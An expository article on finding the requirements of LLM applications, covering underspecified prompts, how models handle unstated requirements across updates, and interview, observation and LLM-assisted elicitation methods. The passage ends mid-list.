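# Finding the requirements of an LLM application before deployment

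## Missing requirements in LLM applications and why they go unnoticed

An LLM application is software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise medical notes. Some applications can also call other software to send an email, change a file or issue a refund. The companies that make these products usually rent access to a model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than train their own, and they direct it with written instructions.

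Those instructions are the prompt, which is written in ordinary prose. The application sends it to the model along with each user's request, so the same text applies to thousands of conversations that the developers will never see. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 such prompts from public code on GitHub for *Prompts in the Wild*. Most (64%) consist of two messages, nearly always a "system" message for the fixed instructions and a "user" message for the input that changes. The average prompt contains 2.28 constraints, meaning restrictions or rules about style and format, and 27.4% contain none.

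A requirement states something the application must do or avoid, specifically enough that someone can judge an output against it. "Be helpful" is too vague to judge against, unlike "Mention visa rules when the trip crosses a border." Requirements start with stakeholders, the people who use the application, pay for it, operate it or are affected by it. Software engineers call the process of finding requirements "elicitation", and it draws on documents, analysis and observed behaviour as well as conversation, because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and nobody thinks of some needs until something has gone wrong.

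### A trip adviser and the gaps in its prompt

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; final version in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) uses a holiday-planning prompt from the internet as its leading example. The prompt instructs the model to act as a trip adviser, give personalised recommendations in a friendly, casual and enthusiastic tone, ask about interests and dietary restrictions, and not handle bookings. It contains nothing about visas or the weather.

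Suppose a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, and the model returns an itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. The itinerary doesn't violate any instruction, but it doesn't mention visas or the weather, so the user may reach the border without a visa or plan a day outdoors in a storm.

Yang and colleagues call this underspecification, which they define as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The omitted requirements have to be essential, because no prompt states everything and extra detail does not always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), for instance, reports 47 programming problems on which several models consistently did better when the prompt was vaguer or left details out. The competing behaviours also all have to be valid. Replies with and without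 a visa reminder both comply with the trip adviser's prompt, so the prompt gives no basis for calling either a bug. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who build LLM products at Microsoft, and one of them said that "What is a bug?" was the hardest question and caused many arguments.

Ordinary chatbot users often leave requirements out of their prompts, usually with little harm, because they can read the reply and try again. Omissions are riskier for developers, whose prompts have to work for every request and who are not there to read the replies.

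### Why trial and error misses requirements

Most developers find requirements by a simple loop. They write a short prompt, try it on a few inputs, notice something they dislike and add an instruction against it. There is good sense in this, because the model supplies a great deal of common sense unprompted and it would be tedious to write all of that down. But the loop can only turn up a requirement when some output breaks it in front of a person who sees that it is broken. Yang and colleagues describe requirements that slip through for different reasons:

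- A conditional requirement applies only to some requests. Visas matter only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the adviser on weekends in the home country never meets the problem.
- Some requirements are rarely violated, and yet the violation is serious. An adviser that almost never suggests a dangerous activity will look perfectly safe over twenty itineraries.
- Some violations are hard to recognise. An itinerary should group sites that lie close together, but the text reads the same whether they are two kilometres apart or sixty, and few people check a map.

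The effort can be put into numbers. Let *r* be the share of requests to which the requirement applies, *v* the share of those in which the model violates it, and *n* the chance that the developer notices a violation on reading it. One output then exposes the requirement with probability *r* × *v* × *n*, and a run of *N* outputs all fail to expose it with probability (1 − *rvn*)^*N*. To find the requirement with probability *s*, the developer must read

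*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *rvn*)

outputs. Yang and colleagues work through a requirement that applies to 20% of requests, that the model violates half the time and that nobody could overlook. Finding it with 95% probability takes 29 outputs. If the developer notices only every second violation, the same formula gives 59. For a requirement that always applies but that the model violates once in a hundred replies, it gives 299, and all of this reading buys one requirement, for one version of the prompt and one version of the model.

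Even these counts are probably too low. The formula assumes that the outputs are independent draws from the requests users will make, but developers tend to invent test requests that resemble one another. The larger problem is that *n* can be close to zero. A developer who has never needed a visa, for example, may read the China itinerary and see nothing wrong with it. Reading more outputs won't help that developer, so someone else has to check them.

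The outputs often give little hint of a missing requirement either. Replies that differ when the same request is run several times can reveal a choice the prompt left open, but the replies often agree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from programming tasks and found that, for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark and the model, all ten programs the model wrote behaved identically. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents, which search the web and write reports, may respond to a vague query with a well-cited answer to a different question, usually without any sign that information was missing. It is therefore unsurprising that ten of the 26 people whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed described bugs or overlooked edge cases that had reached production.

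### What models do with requirements that nobody stated

Whether omitting a requirement from a prompt does any harm depends on what the model does by default. Yang and colleagues measured this on three tasks: planning trips, describing products for an online shop and explaining code. For each task they assembled 20 plausible requirements, partly from existing prompts and partly with a language model's help, each of which at least one of three human annotators had picked as important. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, varying the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts and they could compare the model's behavior with and without it.

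A validator checked each output against each requirement. Some validators were short programs, and others were language models following a written checking plan. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts from the language-model validators and agreed with 95.6% of them, which is accurate enough for comparisons of the size that follow. The tested models were GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta.

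Leaving a requirement out lowered average accuracy by 22.6%, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models satisfied an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs, which Yang and colleagues describe as guessing the requirement. The rate was 70.7% for format rules, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements.

The result for conditional requirements is worse than it looks, because the language-model validators were told to count a requirement as met whenever it did not apply to the request. If one trip in five crosses a border, an adviser that never mentions visas would score 80% on the visa requirement. Despite this advantage, conditional requirements reached the 98% mark less than half as often as requirements that apply to every request (53.2%).

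Developers also neglect conditional requirements, which made up 40% of all requirements in this study but only 14.3% of those that came from existing prompts. In the much larger GitHub collection, Basmov and colleagues labelled 2.9% of instruction blocks as conditional, though they used a language model for the labelling and searched only Python code, so the figure may be somewhat off. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told to, so developers seem to devote much of the prompt to things the model would have done anyway.

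The 41.1% figure is not a reliable estimate for other applications because it depends on the mix of requirements, and a list full of formatting rules would raise it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements, and accuracy was 83.6% for stated requirements against 59.5% for unstated ones. Accuracy was higher for stated requirements on every task, but the size of the gap varied.

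### How a good guess conceals a gap

Suppose the trip adviser runs on a model that mentions visas even though the prompt doesn't ask it to. Every test looks fine and no user complains, so the team has no reason to notice that the application needs a visa reminder. The requirement is still missing from the prompt, and the reminder appears only because of how one particular model behaves, which no test checks.

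A model's default behaviour can change when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the share among stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to meet the unstated requirement that they be easy to skim. A developer who had seen only the May version would have had no reason to write that requirement down.

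Teams cannot avoid this by staying with a model they like, because providers retire old models on their own schedule, with between two weeks' and a year's notice. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini, one of the models in the study, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) estimated that developers of open-source projects made 82% of their migrations after the old model's shutdown date. Of the code changes that Kim matched to a retirement, 8% modified a prompt and 4.5% mentioned a suite of tests. Most developers just replaced the model's name. A team that does this learns from its users what the old model had been doing for it. Checking carefully is laborious, and one of the Microsoft interviewees told Nahar and colleagues that "you have to go through everything again" after a new model or a new prompt.

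A rising average score can hide declines on individual items. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average on an instruction-following test by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the items in that test got reliably worse, with pass rates falling by at least 20 points. Updates to newer models can therefore still make some items worse. However, Xu and Wu looked only at instructions stated in the prompt, and the finding that performance on unstated requirements declines about twice as often still rests on older models.

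Changing the prompt can also affect how well a model meets unstated requirements. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a model's accuracy on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was missing from the prompt. However, an apparent loss can come from how the test is run. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, let three automatic tools rewrite prompts to raise a single score, then checked whether the model still followed the other instructions in those prompts. On one question-answering task, the citation requirement showed net losses of 10.7 to 41.6 points, nearly all caused by a cap of 200 tokens (fragments of words) on each reply. The rewritten prompts led the model to reason at length before answering, so the cap cut many replies off before the answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens,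 the losses nearly disappeared.

Han and Kim conclude that rewriting the prompt does less damage than they had expected, which is fair for the citations and answers the prompt asked for. But their results also include an example of an unstated requirement. The whole reply had to fit into 200 tokens, and the prompt didn't mention this limit. Replies to the original prompt met it by accident, and only 0.7% failed to yield a usable answer, compared with 29.5% for the rewritten prompts.

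### Measurements on later models

The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models guess more of the missing requirements, so the problem may have shrunk since then. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on 2026 models, but several groups have tested related abilities.

*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on writing short programs from descriptions with some details removed. The model passed the visible test 94.3% of the time, but on average 54.5% of the passing programs broke at least one constraint that had been removed from the description. The failures were consistent, since for 45 of 47 problems either every passing program met the hidden constraints or none did. The study is a small pilot, and some of its constraints were impossible to guess. For example, no reader of "swap the case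 of each letter" could infer that a string without letters should be returned reversed. The 54.5% therefore includes both lapses of common sense and failures to meet requirements that only the developer could have supplied. In both cases, the remedy for a team is to find the requirement and state it.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone. In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing a pair of earphones, but doesn't mention that the phone must play both audio channels in each ear. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the conditions in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This doesn't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the designers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. The differences between versions are more informative, with GPT-5 passing 44.9% of scenarios,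 GPT-5.1 only 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 33.7%. A team that relied on GPT-5 to guess unstated requirements would have seen its pass rate fall by more than half after upgrading to GPT-5.1, at least on scenarios as hard as these.

A model that answers correctly may not have noticed the unstated requirement. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with a question that had spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Many models said walk, although the car has to be there. The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden constraint and reverses the sensible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the constraint in practically every trial where it applied. But it also chose the option the constraint would have required in 18% of trials where the constraint was gone,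 compared with 31% for GPT-5.4 and about 10% for human raters.

Some correct answers come from a general tendency towards caution. If the trip adviser includes a visa reminder in the China itinerary, that is only weak evidence that the model links visas to crossing a border. A developer would learn more by also requesting a domestic trip and checking whether the reminder disappears.

Real conversations suggest that users leave a lot unsaid. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up messages in 12,000 conversations to identify what users had wanted from the first reply but had not received. It found an average of 2.91 such expectations per conversation. The study selected conversations rich in feedback, so the average chat will show fewer. Still, these were real users' needs, and they came to light only because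 the first reply fell short.

Stronger models fill more gaps, and in 2026 the trip adviser may well mention visas. But nothing in the later tests suggests that models fill gaps reliably, or that the next version will fill the same ones.

### Found, judged important, met

People say that an application "missed a requirement" to mean that nobody found the requirement, that the people responsible didn't judge it important, or that the application doesn't meet it. It helps to check for each problem separately because the remedies differ.

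The visa reminder can go wrong at any of these points. The team may never have thought of it. They may have considered it and decided against it, which would be right for a company that sells only domestic holidays but a mistake for most others. Or they may have written it into the prompt, and the model still omits it from one reply in ten. Most of the trouble described above comes from a fourth case, in which the application meets a requirement that nobody has found.

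Most of the figures so far measure only whether outputs meet requirements. Yang and colleagues started with requirements that somebody had already found and at least one annotator had judged important, so their 41.1% does not measure how many requirements a team would have thought of. Whether a requirement is important is a separate question, on which reasonable people differ. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement on a single vote because stakeholders have different priorities.

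The same limit applies to a team's own tests. Suppose the trip adviser passes 95% of its team's checks. That score measures how well the adviser meets the requirements on the team's list. If the visa reminder isn't on the list, the adviser can omit it from every reply and still score 95%.

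## Interviewing and observing the people affected

Interviews and observation let a team learn from the experience of the people affected before it builds anything. For example, a developer who has never needed a visa may not think of a visa reminder, but a traveller whom an airline once turned away at the gate for lacking a visa will probably mention it within minutes.

### Choosing whom to see

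The work starts with a list of stakeholders. For the trip adviser, the list should include travellers and also people who never use the application themselves, such as the children who come along on the trip, the support staff who take complaints and the lawyers who will have to defend a bad recommendation.

No team can interview everyone affected, and picking people at random is likely to miss needs that few of them have. Suppose that one in fifty travellers uses a wheelchair, and that four in five wheelchair users would mention step-free stations in an interview. The chance that at least one of thirty randomly chosen travellers would bring up the need is only 38%, compared with 99% for three wheelchair users. A team is therefore more likely to find such needs by looking for people whose circumstances might change what they need, such as first-time flyers, parents, people with two passports,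 and people who gave up on a similar product.

### Asking about the last time

People asked "What would you like from a travel assistant?" tend to give answers like "good recommendations", which nobody can test. They give details when asked about a recent case, because they have something specific to remember. The invented answers below show how a question can lead to a requirement.

| Interviewee | Question | Possible answer | Requirement it might yield |
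|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | "Take me through your last trip abroad, from the first search to boarding. Where did you get stuck?" | "At check-in. My passport was about to expire." | If the trip crosses a border, tell the user to check visa and passport rules with an official source. |
| Parent | "Show me the plan for your last family holiday. What did you drop once you were there?" | "Every second museum." | If children are travelling, plan no more than two major sights a day. |
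| Travel agent | "What did you last talk a customer out of?" | "A beach week in the monsoon." | If the dates fall in a season of severe weather, mention it before the itinerary. |
| Support worker | "Which complaint took longest to sort out last week?" | "A couple who found the palace closed." | Tell the user to confirm opening days for every sight that needs a ticket. |

Decent evidence supports asking specific questions. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) review several experiments in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*. In one, Pitts and Browne asked 54 practising analysts to find the requirements for an online grocery shop, and specific prompts produced a larger and more complete set of requirements than general questions did. In another, Agarwal and Tanniru found that novices with a structured list of questions learned more from an interview than experienced practitioners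 who improvised.

The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* takes this further by having interviewers go through an operation step by step with experts, usually more than 15. At each step, the interviewers ask what is missing from the description, what good and bad performance looks like, and which errors the expert has made or seen. This takes three to six months, which few software teams have, but a team could go through the planning of one trip the same way in an afternoon.

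### What people leave out, and why watching helps

Even good questions miss tacit knowledge, which people have but don't put into words. *Unknown knowns tacit knowledge in requirements engineering* (2011) lists several reasons why it stays hidden. A travel agent may deliberately withhold a trick of the trade, not realise that it matters, struggle to explain it or be unaware of knowing it.

Leaving things unsaid is normally sensible. As Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, it saves people who share a background from spelling everything out. Two travel agents don't need to remind each other that some countries turn away travellers whose passports expire within a few months. But a developer who interviews one of them may not know this, and the agent has no particular reason to mention it.

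Medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the decisions it requires, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, which summarises earlier studies. Systematic prompting led surgeons to describe 22% more steps on average. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that better questions recover only part of what experts leave out.

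A language model is unlikely to fill in requirements that the developers miss. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) argues that needs nobody has written down will rarely appear in a model's training data, so models will probably do badly on them. A model can guess that a reply should open with a summary because many documents do, but it has much less basis for guessing an agency's unwritten rule about which airport to avoid in August.

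Experts' actions may reveal knowledge they can't explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses language models to infer this tacit knowledge from experts' decisions. A team can also do this by hand. For example, someone can sit beside a travel agent for a morning, note every website the agent opens, every phone call and every written reminder, and afterwards ask what prompted each one. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists this kind of "cued-recall" interview alongside observation and thinking aloud. People may behave differently when watched, so a second visit is often more useful than a longer first one.

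Systematic reviews of elicitation techniques, however, seem to favour interviews over observation. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques, and that card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Dieste and Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) found 30 usable studies among 564 publications, which tested 43 techniques. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, added 13 studies and again found interviews the most effective. Only laddering, in which the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from the answers, did almost as well, and it was harder to apply.

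These findings are a good reason to start with interviews, but they only weakly support relying on interviews alone. Most of the studies had never been repeated, and many left out basic statistics, so the reviewers mainly counted results for and against each claim. Only three of the nine publications in the update contributed to its conclusions. None of those conclusions concerns watching people do their ordinary work, which is rather different from having them think aloud during an experiment. The studies also measured things like how much information a technique produced and how long it took. A morning of watching might add only one fact to the hundred that came out of interviews, but it would still be useful to the team if that fact were the visa rule.

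### Showing a prototype: the maritime case

Some needs emerge only when people have something to react to. Sporsem and Ulfsnes (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems*, followed such a case at a company they call Marcomp, which certifies that ships comply with international regulations. Its round-the-clock help desk has about 60 case handlers, who answer hundreds of questions a day from captains and shipping companies.

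At a two-day workshop in 2023, managers and data scientists had the idea of reusing the 500,000 answers that case handlers had written over the previous 15 years. They planned to use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for text similar to the question and passes it to a language model, here GPT-4, to use in its reply. They assumed the old answers contained the knowledge needed for new ones. The data scientists had doubts and couldn't judge the replies themselves, so they built the system and let case handlers try it.

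The first reactions were good. Junior case handlers liked drawing on their seniors' answers, and many non-native speakers felt the system helped them write clearer English. But when Kat, a maritime engineer, clicked "generate reply" on one question, she got an answer that would have been right a few years earlier. A new rule had since come into force, and none of the stored answers reflected it. Kat deleted the text and wrote the reply herself.

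The data scientists tried adding the rulebook to the store. That failed because the rules for different ships were so similar that a question about passenger ships brought up rules for container ships. They then built a filter that let case handlers exclude answers from before a chosen year. Case handlers soon found that the right answer also depended on the type of ship, its age and the country whose flag it flies, so the team added filters for these.

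Even this left gaps. Sister ships under different management may need different answers, and case handlers sometimes rang the surveyor who had inspected a vessel to learn things that no computer system held. Companies like Marcomp also agree among themselves on how to interpret the rules. Kat once received a question whose straightforward answer would have favoured the captain but undermined that consensus. Such an answer could damage Marcomp's reputation or, at worst, lead to the company losing its authority to issue certificates. A generated reply can look flawless and still make this mistake. The data scientists saw no practical way to prevent it with the answers they had, so they made sure that a case handler checks every reply before sending it, even in the simplest cases.

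The data scientists believed that they could discover the missing context only by watching case handlers react to early versions. They seem partly right, since no interview would have revealed that the search software confuses passenger ships with container ships. But phone calls to surveyors were part of the job before anybody built a prototype, so the data scientists could have learned about them earlier. And if someone at the workshop had asked case handlers, "Which of your answers from five years ago would be wrong today?", the filter by year might have been a requirement from the start.

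Meeting a requirement can also create new ones. The junior case handlers had been particularly enthusiastic about the system, but they lacked the many years of experience that one of the data scientists said it takes to choose the right filters. Sporsem and Ulfsnes studied only this one company and had not yet measured whether the system improved its work.

### From notes to testable requirements

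Interviews and observation produce stories, which the team then has to turn into requirements. For each story, the team asks when the need arises, what the application should do then, and how somebody could tell from the output whether it did. The traveller's story about check-in yields a condition (the trip crosses a border) and a behaviour (tell the user to check visa and passport rules). It helps to show the traveller two itineraries, one that meets the draft requirement and one that doesn't. If the traveller prefers the one that doesn't, the team has misunderstood something.

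Interviewers can leave out much of what they learned when they write up an interview. Aranda and colleagues ran experiments with 134 people, mostly students, about a messaging application and a battery-recycling process. Most participants interviewed a client for 30 minutes and then wrote down everything they had learned. The people playing the client worked from a checklist of just over 50 elements, so the researchers could count what was missing. The average report contained 35% of the elements for messaging and 42% for recycling, and experienced analysts noticed much the same elements as novices.

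The reports also tended to cover the same topics. Nearly everyone wrote about users and messages, or batteries and the machine that sorts them, and few mentioned the elements least closely related to these. Two analysts who each find 40% of the elements will find 80% between them only if they find none of the same ones. Interviews about trip planning would probably also concentrate on sights and hotels, with less attention to visas. Preparing a list of topics in advance can help the interviewer bring up less obvious ones.

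In two further experiments, Aranda and colleagues replaced the interview with a recording that described the whole subject. The students' reports still contained only 35% of the elements for messaging and 56% for recycling. When the same students then filled in a questionnaire, the figures rose to 71% and 67%, so they evidently knew a good deal that they hadn't written down. Some of the gain may be guesswork, since anyone who has used a messaging application could answer a few of the questions without listening. The sample was also small, with only 24 students.

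A team can reduce this loss by recording the interviews and having several people read the transcripts. Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, gave 30 transcripts to seven readers or groups of readers, who on average spotted 54% of the needs in them. The professional researcher came near the bottom, below the students and the engineers who were going to use the results. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have fixed ideas of what a need looks like and so miss the surprising ones.

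### How quickly new needs run out

Griffin and Hauser also measured how many new needs each additional interview revealed. The 30 transcripts were about coolers, picnic baskets and other ways of carrying food, and they contained 220 different needs. Only one person mentioned each of 38 needs, while the most common need came up in 24 interviews. Griffin and Hauser shuffled the order of the interviews 70,000 times and found that 20 customers would on average have supplied over 90% of the 220 needs.

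To estimate how many needs nobody had voiced, they assumed that every customer voices need *i* with the same probability *pᵢ*. Then *n* interviews reveal that need with probability 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*. Some needs are much likelier to come up than others, and Griffin and Hauser described this spread with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Averaged over all needs, the share that *n* interviews reveal is

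*E*ₙ = 1 − [Γ(*n* + *β*) Γ(*α* + *β*)] / [Γ(*n* + *α* + *β*) Γ(*β*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The food-carrier data gave *α* = 1.45 and *β* = 7.64, which leads to these values:

| Interviews | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all needs revealed | 16% | 51% | 70% | 84% | 90% | 96% |

By this estimate, there were about 245 needs, 25 of which never came up. The first interview reveals about 39 needs, the eleventh adds five or six, and the thirtieth adds one. The model slightly overestimates how many needs two to twelve interviews reveal, but fits well after that.

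Interviews are expensive, which is one reason people are interested in having language models conduct them. Griffin and Hauser estimate the full cost at $1,000 to $2,000 per interview, mostly for the staff who observe, read and summarise. Focus groups didn't save time in a second study, on office equipment, where two one-hour interviews revealed 51% of the needs and a two-hour focus group revealed 50%.

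Griffin and Hauser suggest that 20 to 30 interviews will find 90% to 95% of customer needs. A team building an open-ended assistant should be wary of that figure, because the share of needs that interviews find varies even between conventional products. One interview revealed a third of the known needs for office equipment but less than a fifth of those for food carriers. Griffin and Hauser thought that better interviewing or the change of product might explain the difference.

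The bigger problem is the assumption that customers are interchangeable. Griffin and Hauser studied one market segment at a time, and people who carry a packed lunch have fairly similar problems. A general assistant serves many segments at once, and the wheelchair example shows how easily 30 interviews can miss a need that matters greatly to a few people. The formula also covers only needs that customers might voice. Travellers who have never seen an assistant invent visa rules may not think to ask that the trip adviser avoid doing so. When interviews stop producing anything new, the team has learned that these people have little more to say in answer to these questions, but many needs may still be undiscovered.

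### When experts run short of time

Experts have other work to do, so a team may get much less of their time than it wants. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team coped with this. Szymanski spent 12 weeks in summer 2025 with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were mainly consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give lecturers this kind of advice every day.

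The developers first hoped to record real consultations but gave up the idea because lecturers talk to the consultants in confidence, and recording might have changed the conversation or kept people away. They staged a few consultations with four participants, but the transcripts needed heavy editing and didn't read like exchanges with a chatbot. So they built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and experts typed their advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 dialogues. That was too few to train the chatbot, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial dialogues in the same style. They had no time to evaluate these directly and looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

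The experts found the simulator tiring. One expert could get through only two or three dialogues at a sitting before the problems began to repeat, and suggested speaking instead of typing. The same expert was uneasy about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the work. The short written replies also left out much of the experts' reasoning, the tacit knowledge the team most needed.

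The developers first drafted the evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice, which turned out to be too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who revised the draft, compared their own opinions of sample replies with the scores from a language model judge, and tried the chatbot. The experts made the criteria more descriptive and pointed out the judge's mistakes, but some lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. Most of their edits were small because they couldn't change a criterion and see the new scores immediately. Experts later said they would have liked to see the criteria in advance and test their changes live, both of which seem easy to arrange.

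The developers had also wanted the experts to rate whole conversations, but this proved too tedious. The developers did the rating themselves, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge, and used the model judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model. But neither the developers nor the model judge could be relied on to detect a need missing from the criteria, and the experts had spent only an hour and a half on those. With so little expert time available, it would be better to use it for unusual cases and disagreements with the model judge than for routine scoring.

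The technical lead also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most of the scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for telling two models apart, but not for choosing requirements, because the next model may fail requirements that this one meets.

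## Language models as interviewers and as simulated users

A team that can't conduct thirty interviews may hand some of the work to a language model. If the model interviews people or goes through interview transcripts, the information still comes from people. If the model plays the user, its answers come from its training data and instructions, so the team has to ask how closely they resemble what a real user would say.

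### A chatbot that conducts the interview

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built an interviewer by prompting GPT-4o. Early versions behaved like an assistant and waited for instructions, so the researchers told the model to take the lead. It then asked too many questions at once, so they limited it to one question at a time, or two on the same topic. The short version of the prompt is three sentences long and includes the instruction to "bombard the stakeholder with questions". A longer version adds a five-step interview guide based on published advice. The researchers also trained an older model on 50 transcripts of student interviews, but dropped it because it became incoherent and once switched languages.

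Korn and colleagues tested the two prompts, one short and one long, in 33 interviews. The participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a business and played its owner. The business was either a hair and nail salon that needed appointment software or three ski resorts that needed a booking system. The researchers had derived eight requirements from the salon description and twelve from the ski description. With the short prompt, the chatbot fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%. The long prompt did no better, and two of the salon requirements did not come up in any interview that used it.

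This is higher than the 35% to 42% that Aranda and colleagues measured for human interviewers, but their checklist had over 50 elements, and it is easier to cover most of a list of eight. Korn and colleagues compared the chatbot with people only on interviewing mistakes, such as asking very long questions or failing to summarise, and it did about as well as students with some training.

The chatbot was good at following up. With the short prompt, 44% of its questions went deeper into something specific to the conversation, and another 15% introduced a new idea, such as a loyalty programme for the salon. New ideas can remind interviewees of things they forgot to mention, but they can also lead interviewees to give the model's answers instead of their own. When one participant couldn't describe how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. If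 the interviewee then agrees, the transcript contains a requirement that came from the model. A milder option is to have GPT-4o suggest follow-up questions to a human interviewer, who decides which ones to ask, as in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-up Question Generation*.

Some errors were more specific to chatbots. In one interview the chatbot estimated the project's price with no basis, and in another it asked for an email address. It also wrapped up quickly when people seemed short of time, sometimes without asking who else it should talk to. That question matters because the answer may lead to stakeholders the team has overlooked.

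The bigger limitation is that a student played the salon owner from a page of notes. Since the list of requirements came from the same notes, the study shows how much of a written brief the chatbot can recover, but it can't show that the chatbot would find a real owner's needs, least of all those the owner has trouble putting into words. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a company's HR chatbot whose requirements can be traced to real stakeholders' accounts, but notes that there is still no comparative evidence of how complete the elicitation was.

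### Questions that model interviewers don't ask

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the interviewee with a model to test interviewers on more than two businesses. Annotators wrote a short opening request for each of 101 full website descriptions, leaving out details that a client might not think to mention. For example, a request might include a search function but omit what users can search by. The 632 omitted details are the hidden requirements. A GPT-5 model plays the client and reveals a detail only if a question concerns it. The same model, in a separate role, judges each question. The interviewer can ask up to 20 questions and decides when to stop.

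The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, drew out 32% of the hidden requirements. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Hidden requirement | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction (how users operate the site) | 48% | 19% | 8% |
| Content (what information it shows) | 46% | 13% | 12% |
| Visual style (layout and appearance) | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
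| All | 32% | 13% | 8% |

Some models stopped too early. GLM-4.7 averaged fewer than four turns, although the average scenario hides about six requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns but still found only 13% of the hidden requirements, so stopping early wasn't the only problem. Letting the models reason before each question led them to useful questions sooner, but it didn't reliably increase the total number of requirements they found. With reasoning, DeepSeek's share fell to 19%, probably because it stopped after about six turns instead of eleven.

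No model got beyond 1% on visual style. For the trip adviser, the equivalent might be whether people want a table or a story, or how chatty the replies should be. Adding appearance to the interviewer's list of topics seems an easy fix. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) goes further, guiding the model with an ontology, a structured map of the kinds of requirement to cover. It reports better coverage and more efficient questioning than plain models on 101 scenarios, apparently the same ones.

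The scores are low partly because ReqElicitGym measures how well a model guesses the details that annotators removed. The simulated client has no other needs, and it answers questions about anything else by politely saying that it doesn't care. If an interviewer asks whether blind customers will use the site, a real client might realise that they will, but in ReqElicitGym the question gets no credit.

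Jin and colleagues checked the simulated client against 33 interviews with what they call real users. The simulated client and the users mostly revealed requirements at the same points, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, the interviews are about the same salon and ski resorts as Korn and colleagues' interviews, and in the same numbers, so the "real users" were probably students playing a role.

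### Inferring unstated needs from real interviews

Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, left the interviewing to people and used a model only on the transcripts. They worked with eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems for cyberattacks. Its staff had conducted twelve interviews of about an hour each, in which analysts, managers and directors described their work and what slowed them down. The method, called LENS, then has two steps, both of which use Claude Sonnet 4.5:

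1. The model extracts what the interviewees asked for. It writes each request as a user story ("As a [role], I want [goal], so that [reason]") and links it to the passage it came from.
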